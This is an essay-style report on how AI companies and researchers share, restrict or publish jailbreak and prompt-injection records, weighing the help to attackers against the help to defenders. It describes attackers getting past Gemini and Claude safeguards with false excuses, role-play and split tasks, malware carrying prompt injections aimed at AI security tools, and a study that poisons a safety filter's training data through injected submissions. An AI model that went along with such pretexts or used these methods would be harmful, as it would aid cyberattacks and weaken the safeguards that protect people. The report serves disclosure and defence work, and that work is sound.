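A detailed record of an attack can reveal how a company's product works, because recipients may need to know the chatbot's hidden instructions, the filter that failed, or the model version to reproduce the attack. Chang and colleagues could trace a model to its pretraining run by looking at which prompts worked on it, so a full table of successes and failures might also show that two products share an underlying model. A company can reduce this risk by sharing only the attack and the overall success rate it measured, and letting recipients run their own tests.

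Different formats are another obstacle. JailbreakBench stores the prompt, the response and a verdict, AVID describes a problem in a system, and ATLAS describes a technique. A detailed record is easy to convert into a general one, but the reverse is impossible because nobody can recover a prompt from the name of its technique. Two companies may also hold the same jailbreak in different words, with no common identifier to link the records. If both report it, the attack looks twice as common as it is.

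The table compares the main channels as they stood in early December 2026.

| Channel | Who can see the material | What it mainly contains | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Jailbreaks and other serious risks, probably with some working inputs | In use, with plans to admit others |
| MITRE incident sharing | Contributors | Anonymised incident reports | Launched in October 2024 |
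| MITRE ATLAS | Anyone | Techniques, countermeasures and case studies | Public |
| AVID | Anyone | Reports of failures in AI systems | Rebuilt in 2026 |
| AI-ISAC | Companies and agencies | Threats, vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI | Planned |
| Gold Eagle | Software suppliers, operators of essential services and agencies | Software flaws found with AI | Launched in July 2026 |

Outsiders can see techniques and reports, but the exchange most likely to include new jailbreaks is closed to them. This affects businesses as well as academic researchers. Google, Meta and OpenAI have released models that anyone can download, and products built on those models inherit many of their weaknesses. The businesses that make these products run their own copies of the models, so a filter the original developer adds to its own chatbot doesn't protect them. They may need the records as much as the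 Forum's members do.

Outsiders can use alternatives such as public research archives and the threat feed from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose existing tools check software and AI agents for flaws, plans to create a Shared AI Findings Exchange. If the Forum opened its repositories to every business that uses a member's model, thousands of businesses would have access to the jailbreaks, and one leak would be enough to make them public. A member could instead send those businesses a filter trained on the jailbreaks, or test their products against the jailbreaks and share only the success rates.

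## Does a public catalogue help attackers?

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, gave anyone a ranked list of jailbreaks and later supplied much of the data for research on detecting them. Alex Albert started the site as a student and later joined Anthropic. Users uploaded prompts, which appeared after a brief check. People with an account voted a prompt up if it worked and down if it didn't, and the site ranked prompts by net votes.

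The ranking saved visitors a lot of trial and error. On 9 June 2023 the top entry was a role-play prompt with a blank at the end, where users could type any request without understanding why the prompt worked. A high vote total could be out of date, though, because votes from March still counted after a developer had blocked the prompt in May, unless the voters changed them.

The same votes also helped defenders. Piet and colleagues explain that the best test of a jailbreak detector would use real traffic from AI companies, but privacy rules prevent this. They instead estimated what attackers were using from archived copies of JailbreakChat, which recorded the popular jailbreaks on each date, and built the JailbreaksOverTime dataset from that estimate.

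Xinyue Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 public jailbreak prompts from websites, forums and chat groups between December 2022 and December 2023. In the researchers' tests, five of them had a success rate of 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days. The tests don't show how often anyone used the prompts to do harm.

### What providers have seen attackers do

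The most direct evidence comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), a report on how government-linked hackers and propagandists used Gemini. TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini* reports that the misuse involved groups from more than 20 countries. Their jailbreak attempts were basic and relied on publicly available prompts. Fortune (2025) describes one group that tried several public jailbreaks to get code for an attack tool, without success. Google saw no jailbreaks that attackers had designed specifically for Gemini.

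Public prompts had therefore reached well-resourced attackers but had not helped them much against Gemini. Google may have trained Gemini on the same prompts, which would mean that publishing them helped the defender. Or the prompts may have stopped working for unrelated reasons, such as a general improvement in safety training. Google could find out which by testing the prompts on versions of Gemini trained with and without them.

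By late 2025, attackers had found that a simpler method, lying about who they were or why they wanted help, sometimes worked. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a group linked to China that asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer the group had already broken into. Gemini refused, but it gave useful information after the group claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition. The group later used the same excuse when asking for help with phishing and other attacks. Members of an Iranian group claimed to be students or to be writing a paper.

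Attackers can think of an excuse like that without a catalogue. It's also hard to block because, as Google points out, the same questions would be harmless from a real contestant. Google says it has since strengthened Gemini and its filters against this kind of request.

The same report contains a clearer case of attackers using published material. FRUITSHELL is a publicly available program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It contains fixed prompts, a form of prompt injection, intended to mislead AI security tools that examine it. Google has seen FRUITSHELL in real operations but doesn't report whether the prompts fooled any security tool.

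Other companies have seen attackers rely on excuses too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The group told Claude that it worked for a security company carrying out defensive tests, and split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent.

Google's 2026 reports describe similar methods. In the May 2026 edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, a group linked to China asks Gemini to act as a security expert, and a malicious Android program contains a prompt that gives Gemini a harmless role. Google judged that attackers had not yet made a breakthrough in bypassing the core safeguards of the leading models. The November 2026 edition describes attackers moving beyond basic prompting to teams of autonomous AI agents.

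### Criminal services

Some criminals sell access to AI models that will help with crime. In 2024, Zilong Lin and colleagues published a study of 212 malicious services and projects built on language models. They identified eight underlying models and 182 prompts that got around safeguards. Sellers clearly used jailbreaks, but the count doesn't show whether they wrote the prompts or copied them from public lists.

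A more recent example is Xanthorox, which ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, according to the February 2026 edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. Its sellers had advertised it as a custom AI that ran on their own computers. Google found that criminals struggle to develop their own models. Services like Xanthorox therefore depend on getting past other companies' safeguards. Google shut down the accounts it could link to Xanthorox.

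A seller in this position has a reason to keep a good jailbreak secret, because the model's developer could block it once it became public, but the secret doesn't always last. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* that a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim built a commercial attack tool on jailbroken Claude models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that other criminals then began to test the jailbreak method and pass it on. Criminals can evidently share jailbreaks without a public research archive, although an archive is easier for a newcomer to find.

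### What the reports can miss

AI companies can report only the misuse they detect, and failed jailbreaks are probably easier to detect than successful ones. Suppose 100 groups try public jailbreaks and 10 succeed. If a company detects 80% of the failures but only 10% of the successes, it will see 72 failures and one success, so the success rate will appear to be 1.4% rather than 10%. Companies also have an interest in reporting that their safeguards held.

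An attack that fails on one company's model may still work on a weaker one. The suffixes found on Vicuna, for example, worked far more often on GPT-3.5 than on GPT-4. An attacker needs the attack to work on only one model that is capable enough. Google's May 2026 report describes a group using software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, which would make it easy to try a rejected prompt on another model.

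Evidence from attackers' own computers avoids some of these problems. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes prompt logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from machines on which attackers were running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Such logs can include successes that the AI companies missed. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers got past safeguards by splitting a malicious task across several sessions and by claiming ownership.

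Talos could collect logs only from machines it had access to, so the sample probably leaves out the most careful attackers. Still, the findings are consistent with what Google and Anthropic reported. The successful methods were simple enough to describe in a sentence, and an attacker who has read that sentence hardly needs the exact prompt. Removing exact prompts from a catalogue therefore gives little protection against such attacks.

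### When publication helps defenders more

Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe offer a way to weigh the two effects in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019). They wrote it before jailbreaks existed in their present form, and it covers AI research in general. Much of their framework comes down to three questions:

- **Would attackers find the method anyway?** If they already know it or would soon discover it, publication does little extra harm. The same question applies to defenders, who gain nothing from a record of an attack they already know.
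- **Can attackers use it?** A gradient-based attack takes technical skill and access to a model's parameters. A template from JailbreakChat takes only copying and pasting.
- **Is there a fix, and will it spread?** Publication does more good if defenders can find a remedy and get it to everyone who is exposed.

The answers interact. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a chatbot, and 600 of them would learn about a jailbreak even if nobody published it. Half the people who know about it can use it, and each of them tries once a month. The jailbreak works 60% of the time at first and 6% after the developer trains a filter on it.

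| What happens | People able to use the jailbreak | Success rate | Successful misuses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes or fixes it | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Somebody publishes it, but there is no fix | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Somebody publishes it, and the developer fixes it | 500 | 6% | 30 |
| Somebody reports it privately, and the developer fixes it | 300 | 6% | 18 |
| Somebody publishes it, and the developer fixes it, but four fifths of attackers keep an old copy of the model | 500 | 60% on the old copy, 6% on the new | 246 |

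Publication eventually prevents 150 misuses a month if the developer would have ignored a private report, although it adds 120 in each month before the fix. If the developer would have acted on a private report just as quickly, publication only adds misuses. These invented numbers don't include the benefit to other companies and researchers, who could use a public record to protect or study their own models.

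A hosted model that the developer has already fixed comes closest to the third row. The model runs on the developer's computers, so a new filter protects every user at once. Sangfor, for instance, could update its filter within a day. A public record is then little help in attacking that product, but the attack may still work on other companies' models. Those companies would learn about it from the catalogue at the same time as the attackers.

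Attackers can immediately use a published working input against a hosted model that nobody has fixed. The harm depends largely on how hard the jailbreak is to discover. Using a fictional competition as an excuse for a request is easy to think of, so publishing it adds little. Publication does more harm when the prompt took thousands of attempts against a well-defended model to find, because few attackers would have found it themselves.

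An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, is harder to protect because the developer can't change copies that people already have. Attackers can keep using the old version, as in the last row of the table. But they can also retrain the model to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. A public list of jailbreaks may therefore add less harm than the table implies, at least for attackers who can retrain a model or find one that someone else has retrained.

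Prompt injections are more dangerous in this case. If a business runs an email assistant on an open-weight model, an attacker can't retrain the business's copy, so a published injection that works on the model is useful to the attacker. The business also needs that record to test its assistant. Publication can help or harm the business, depending on whether it reads the catalogue and updates its system before an attacker tries the injection.

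### Evidence from ordinary software

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish software flaws and the code that exploits them. Measurements show that disclosure attracts attackers. In 2012, Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used data from 11 million computers to study 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Afterwards, the number of attacks increased by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

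The largest increases are less alarming than they sound, because attackers had previously used some of the flaws in only a handful of targeted attacks. The study measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, which doesn't always include publishing exploit code. In 2018, the security company Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute reported that attackers were about seven times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it was available. That comparison probably overstates the effect of publishing the code, because people tend to write code for the flaws most worth attacking.

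Disclosure also speeds up repairs. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made software companies about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. This is the best argument for publishing an attack when a developer has ignored a private warning. The argument is weaker when the developer is already working on a fix.

The comparison with AI models holds only in part. Updating a hosted chatbot is easier than patching ordinary software, because customers don't have to install anything. Many attacks on old software flaws continue because people have not installed the patch. But the fix for a jailbreak or injection is usually less complete than a software patch. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, but argue that nobody should assume the same for AI research.

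Using a software flaw also usually takes attackers more work than using a jailbreak, because a description of a flaw may leave them with days of programming, while a description of a jailbreak can be almost the whole attack. AI models are reducing that difference. Google's May 2026 report describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of prompts to analyse publicly listed flaws and check whether demonstration exploits worked. Google considers work on that scale impractical without AI.

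The same report describes attackers experimenting with an old catalogue. WooYun, a Chinese website where researchers reported software flaws, collected more than 85,000 cases between 2010 and 2016. Somebody turned them into a public add-on for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The cases show a model how experts find flaws, so it can look for similar ones in new code even if the original flaws have been fixed.

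Google doesn't say how much the archive improved the attackers' results, and the archive contains software flaws rather than attacks on models. Still, the case weakens the argument that a catalogue becomes harmless once developers have fixed everything in it. Attackers could use old jailbreaks as examples in the same way, and defenders already do so to generate variants for training filters.

### If attacks are cheap to generate

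Another argument for openness is that attackers can now produce their own jailbreaks automatically, so a catalogue gives them little they couldn't get anyway. Researchers have published the source code of several programs that search for jailbreaks, and attackers can develop attacks privately on an open model before trying them elsewhere. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* describes jailbreaks found on small open-weight models that worked directly on leading commercial systems.

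How much a catalogue helps an attacker depends on the target. One program could jailbreak Vicuna with a few dozen queries, while most searches for attacks on the Qwen model trained on saved injections failed even after hundreds of attempts. A catalogue adds little against a weak model, but a recorded success against a strong one can save an attacker considerable time and money.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking*, found that stored past successes also make automated attack search more efficient. But the age of the records seems to matter a lot. In the tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash, stored attacks on an older model barely helped the strongest attacker, but recent successes against Flash itself did help. A public catalogue of old attacks may therefore do little to help a capable automated attacker, while a leak of recent records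 could help a great deal.

Many attackers don't run searches. Piet and colleagues left automated attacks out of their dataset because they are less common in practice, cost more and require expertise. Even the government-backed groups in Google's first report copied prompts from the internet. A ranked public list is most useful to attackers like these, who want something ready to use. There may be fewer of them as AI agents get better at setting up searches for people who couldn't do it alone.

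The ease of generating attacks also weakens part of the case for publishing, since defenders can run the same programs to produce their own training data. Attackers and defenders will still want records of strategies that the programs don't find. Such a program can end up reusing a few templates, as He and colleagues found, so a new idea from a human attacker could be more useful to either side than thousands of generated prompts.

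## What do organisations publish, restrict or withhold?

Some organisations publish every working attack input they have, while others require people who find attacks to sign contracts that forbid ever describing them. Most policies fall between these extremes, and each withholds some information from defenders as well as attackers.

### From open to closed

JailbreakBench, one of the more open projects, publishes complete prompts with the models' responses. Chao and colleagues give three reasons. The code for most jailbreak methods is already public, so malicious users can make their own prompts. Most of the information that the archive's 100 harmful requests ask for is available through search engines. And developers can train models on the prompts to make them safer.

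The last argument has the best support, since training on stored attacks has made several models much harder to attack. The first doesn't apply to people who would copy a prompt but wouldn't run a search program. The second is weaker than it looks, because an attacker can often reuse the disguise from a published jailbreak for a more dangerous request.

Publication also lets other researchers check results. Many earlier papers withheld their prompts, so nobody could test the success rates they reported. Within two months of JailbreakBench's preliminary release, other teams, including the developers of Google's Gemini 1.5, were using its prompts and test requests. Chao and colleagues sent the prompts to leading AI companies before publication made them available to attackers as well.

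Mozilla's 0DIN programme publishes new data every week in two tiers, as Thal (2026) explains in *Public Disclosures Corpus on Hugging Face and Mozilla Data Collective*. Most records give only the type of flaw, the affected model, the finder's name and a summary of the risk. For a small set of records that it selects, 0DIN also publishes the prompt, the model's response, versions of the prompt for different industries, and signatures for detecting the attack. It does not restrict who may read these fuller records, and the licence lets anyone pass the data on.

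A defender who reads one of the shorter records learns what kind of weakness to look for but can't rerun the attack or train a model on it. An attacker has to work out a prompt from the summary.

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers its archive of jailbreaks in two versions, one public and one restricted. The researchers trained two language models against each other, one to write jailbreaks and one to resist them, and stored the successful jailbreaks. The archive covers all 120 combinations of 12 kinds of harm and ten styles of attack. The public version keeps the structure of each attack but leaves out operational details. The defending model and training code are also public. Anyone who wants the full archive must sign an agreement not to misuse it.

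Yu and colleagues leave the attacking model out of the public release. Its jailbreaks succeeded 67.7% of the time on average against four models it had not trained against, compared with 33.5% before training. The model would be useful to a developer testing a new defence. The paper describes the training method in detail, and the experiments ran on a single machine with eight graphics processors. A skilled group could therefore probably build something similar, though someone who only wants a prompt to paste could not.

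Other researchers publish their code and overall success rates but withhold the attacks, as *ContextualJailbreak* does with its templates. A defender then has to run the search again and may find different attacks, which makes the published success rate hard to check. An attacker also has to run the search, but needs only one successful attack.

Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, promised to release their prompts later and called for controlled access to the method that produced them. Until then, other developers cannot train their models on these prompts. In the paper's tests, training a Llama 3 model on 2,000 of them, paired with refusals, reduced the success rate of the hardest prompts from 70.4% to 0.4%. For one collection made by a different method, the rate fell from 44.6% to 19.4%, but for another it rose from 2.6% to 3.7%. Diao and colleagues also point out that published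 prompts can end up in the training data of later models and stop being a fair test.

AI companies have the strictest policies. In August 2026 only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders a definite way to report jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). To report a jailbreak that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, a researcher has to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement with no end date. Anthropic's agreement bars researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has fixed, unless it consents. Such an agreement keeps the attack from the public, but it may also stop the researcher from warning another company whose model has the same weakness.

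Anthropic is more open about jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report one without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after settling the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the American government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over such a jailbreak days after its launch. Both look for jailbreaks professionally and so see the problem from the finder's side, but the contract terms they quote support their description.

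### Do agreements, redaction and delay work?

A sharing agreement restrains only recipients who intend to honour it, and the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient of an archive has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. With six recipients, the number of companies in the Frontier Model Forum, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 6%. With 100 recipients, it is about 63%.

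Nobody can recall the copies after a leak. JailbreakChat has closed, but its most popular template is still in JailbreakBench. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) merged 48 sources into a public collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts. If one source withdrew its data, its prompts would remain in the merged collection and in every downloaded copy.

Redacting a model's answer about explosives keeps that answer from spreading, but it may not keep attackers from reusing the jailbreak. A jailbreak consists of a request and a disguise for it, and an attacker already has a request. If the record still describes the disguise, a language model may be able to write a new version of it, as defenders already have models do to generate training data for filters. Removing the disguise too would prevent this, but would leave the record of little use to defenders.

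Delaying publication helps people whose model is fixed before the attack is published. When Chao and colleagues tested JailbreakChat's most popular template, it failed on every request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, probably because OpenAI had blocked it. It still worked on 90% of requests to Vicuna, an open-weight model. A longer delay would not have helped people using that version of Vicuna.

Secrecy also harms people who never learn that a record exists, which makes the harm easy to miss. A small company can't test its product against an attack it has never heard of. Outside researchers can't check whether a developer fixed a reported jailbreak, or how long it took. Developers could reduce this second problem, without releasing any prompts, by publishing the number of serious jailbreaks reported to them and the time each one took to fix.

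### From private report to publication

People who find flaws in ordinary software usually tell the company privately, give it time to prepare a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for serious software flaws, gives companies 90 days under its *90+30 policy*. If the company releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch. The deadline puts pressure on the company, and the extra 30 days give users time to install the patch.

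Some users can get protection even earlier. The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows the security company TrendAI to notify the maker of a flawed product and, at the same time, send its own customers a filter that blocks the attack. AI developers could likewise send filters to businesses that use their models, before anyone publishes the jailbreak.

The usual timetable suits attacks that exploit a fault in the software around a model. American government testers found two such faults in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a hijacking attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

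Disclosure of jailbreaks often fails at the first step, reporting the flaw to the company. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a flaw. Only 18% of the companies' policies explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Even a report sent to an official address may not reach a person. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI, now SpaceXAI, a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

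The second step, the fix, is rarely complete. UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested. If a developer reduces a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 6%, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. The finder and the developer therefore need to agree beforehand what counts as fixed, including how many attempts the test allows.

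Google goes further and argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix, so disclosure programmes are the wrong way to handle them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. The *Rapid Response* results support this reply for close variants of a known attack. Google's argument is stronger for attacks that adapt to a new filter, but a developer can still block the reported version while it works on the others.

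0DIN has different disclosure rules for flaws in applications and flaws in models. A company whose application has a flaw gets up to 120 days to fix it. If 0DIN can't reach the company after three attempts in two weeks, it publishes the flaw within 30 days. It has no deadline for publishing a flaw in a model, and does so only when it judges that the flaw no longer has a material effect on mainstream models. A jailbreak that nobody manages to fix could therefore stay private indefinitely, and developers might feel less pressure to keep working on it than they would with a deadline.

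Publication is even harder to schedule when a jailbreak works on several companies' models. If one company fixes it in two days and another takes 80, publishing 30 days after the first fix exposes the second company's users for weeks. *Policy Pulse* (2026) therefore treats such jailbreaks as a problem for companies to coordinate on. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer at once and set a single date for publication. CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to security flaws, has done this for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers at several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC.

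Even a clearinghouse couldn't set a date by which everyone running an open-weight model would be safe, because old copies stay in use.

### What a thief would get

Someone who steals a private catalogue gets attacks that its owner has already tested and sorted. The history of retests may be the most dangerous part, because it shows which attacks still work on which models. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, only recent successes on the same model helped the strongest attacker much.

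Withheld attack information can be stolen, as has happened with ordinary software. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 succeeded because it used attack information stolen from America's National Security Agency, according to ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service an estimated £92 million. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. Hosted chatbots are easier to update, so a theft of jailbreaks that had already been fixed would do less damage than WannaCry. If the jailbreaks still worked, the damage could be worse, because there would be no patch to install.

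A company can limit the damage from a theft by storing the working inputs of unfixed attacks apart from everything else. People who train filters need these inputs, but most employees don't. Progress reports, for example, require only success rates. The company should also log who opens or copies each record. After a theft, the log shows which attacks the thief probably has, so engineers can train a filter on those first. Giving each outside recipient a slightly different wording of a few prompts can help trace a leak, as long as the changes don't affect whether the attack works.

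### Poisoned contributions

An attacker can also do harm by adding records to a catalogue. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the *Rapid Response* process, a version of which Anthropic uses in its safeguards. A language model wrote 3,000 variants of 900 jailbreaks, and a filter was trained on these and 3,000 harmless prompts. The attacker could submit jailbreaks, each of which had to pass a check that it was harmful, but couldn't alter the harmless prompts or any labels.

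Each poisoned submission was a jailbreak that also contained a prompt injection. The injection had no effect when a model checked the submission, but it caused the model that wrote the variants to produce text of the attacker's choice. That text went into the training data labelled as an attack. Eighteen poisoned submissions, 2% of the total, supplied up to 1% of the filter's training data.

Huang and colleagues used this to cause two kinds of failure. In the first, the filter blocked harmless prompts. After they planted harmless questions about law, the filter blocked 98% of other harmless legal questions. Across five targeted subjects, it blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions, compared with 4.7% for subjects they had not targeted. Another version blocked every multiple-choice question, and another blocked at least 95% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, a failure a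 competitor might want to cause. A developer who checked only the overall false alarm rate could easily miss a fault this narrow.

The second kind of failure let harmful requests through. The researchers chose a subject, such as Harry Potter, and took harmless prompts that mentioned it. They removed the mentions and planted the remaining text in the training data as examples of attacks. Similar text was now labelled harmless with the subject and an attack without it, so the filter seems to have learned to treat the subject as a sign of safety. When the researchers added Harry Potter references to harmful requests, the filter missed 87% of them, compared with 6% for a filter trained on clean data. With another subject, it missed 96%.

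The method also worked without the injection, when the researchers put the mislabelled text straight into the training data. The filter then missed 62% to 63% of harmful requests and 94% to 100% of jailbreaks that mentioned the subject. A developer who downloads a public collection could have the same problem if somebody has planted such records in it. Ordinary tests might not reveal the problem unless they include the attacker's chosen subject.

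Huang and colleagues notified the organisations they thought the attack might affect, and got approval to publish. They say they avoided giving practical instructions for carrying out the attack, but they released their code.

### Checking what goes in

Screening submissions helps but doesn't solve the problem. Huang and colleagues used a language model to look for injections, and it missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, an attacker would need about 175 attempts to get 18 through. A catalogue's maintainers should notice that many if they log rejected submissions by contributor, unless the attacker spreads them over many accounts. The model missed 24.1% of the type of injection that was hardest to detect, so about 75 attempts of that type would be enough.

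Cleaning a flagged submission is risky. It removed the whole text in 35% of cases and left traces of the injection in 56%. Rejecting the submission or sending it to a person is safer.

Changing the model that writes the variants had a larger effect. When the researchers used a version of Llama trained to ignore injections, the filter went from blocking 98% of harmless legal questions to blocking none. But they used fixed injections, and this kind of defence has done badly against adaptive ones. A developer can also have a separate model judge each variant before training. In both of the attacks above, the planted text was harmless but labelled as an attack, so this check should catch much of it.

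Existing catalogues check submissions, but mostly for problems other than deliberate corruption. JailbreakBench's organisers may inspect prompts by hand and flag entries with many false successes. This catches errors by the automated judge, but would catch a planted record only by luck. 0DIN tries to validate each report within two weeks and asks for government identification before it pays a bounty. Someone who wants to corrupt the data can avoid the identity check by declining the money.

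With good records of origin, developers can find and remove everything that came from a poisoned source. 0DIN puts a timestamp and a version code on each weekly release, so a developer can tell exactly which data went into a model. Hong and colleagues' merged collection keeps the source of each prompt. Variants need records of origin too, because deleting a bad submission does little good if the variants written from it stay in the training data. After removing the data, the developer has to retrain the filter from a clean starting point, as Sangfor does with every update.

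### One finding, three decisions

In the invented example from the earlier sections, an outside tester reported a phishing jailbreak on 3 March 2026. It worked on chatbot A in 6 of 10 attempts and on chatbot B in 2 of 10.

The first step is to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Quartz (2026) lists its four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The rating can change over time. SecurityBrief UK reports Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been very valuable to attackers, but today it would add nothing because ordinary scanning tools can find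 the flaw.

The phishing jailbreak adds little to an attacker's abilities, since phishing emails are easy to write. But anyone could paste it into a chatbot, and the tester found it within 24 queries, so other people will probably find it too. If it also works for a few other kinds of request, it is moderately serious. The table shows a reasonable plan under three conditions.

| Who receives it | Both chatbots fixed by 20 March | No complete fix | Open-weight model, filter released on 20 March |
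|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of affected models | Full record on 3 March | Full record on 3 March | Full record on 3 March |
| Businesses using the models | Notice of the fix on 20 March | A filter as soon as one is ready | The filter and a test on 20 March |
| Vetted researchers | Full record on 20 March | Full record on 1 June, with access logged | Full record on 20 March |
| The public | Summary on 20 March, prompt on 19 April | Summary and current success rate on 1 June, no prompt | Summary on 20 March, prompt on 19 April |

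In the first case, chatbot A's developer blocks the jailbreak on 5 March, but chatbot B's developer needs until 20 March, so publication has to wait for the second fix. The further 30 days give developers whom the tester didn't know about time to read the summary and check their own models. After that, the prompt is more useful to people building and testing defences than to attackers, who could use it only on unfixed models.

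In the second case, suppose the jailbreak still works on chatbot A in 41 of 100 attempts after retraining. On 1 June, 90 days after the report, the tester publishes the success rate and says that the problem remains. This keeps some pressure on the developer and warns customers without revealing the prompt. The summary should name the type of harm but not describe the role-play, because a description might be enough to reconstruct the prompt. The tester should review the decision every three months. If someone else publishes the prompt first, secrecy no longer protects anyone, and every defender should get the full record at once.

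In the third case, waiting for every copy of the model to become safe would mean never publishing. Businesses get 30 days to install the filter, and then the prompt is published. Attackers who can retrain their own copy gain little from the prompt. A working prompt injection, however, should go only to businesses that can show they run the model, because attackers could use it against businesses' copies if it were published. If the phishing prompt also works on a hosted chatbot with no fix, the tester should follow the second plan instead.

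If a jailbreak gave real help with a biological weapon, its working input should stay private under all three conditions, even after a fix, because a single success on an unpatched model could do more harm than publication could prevent.
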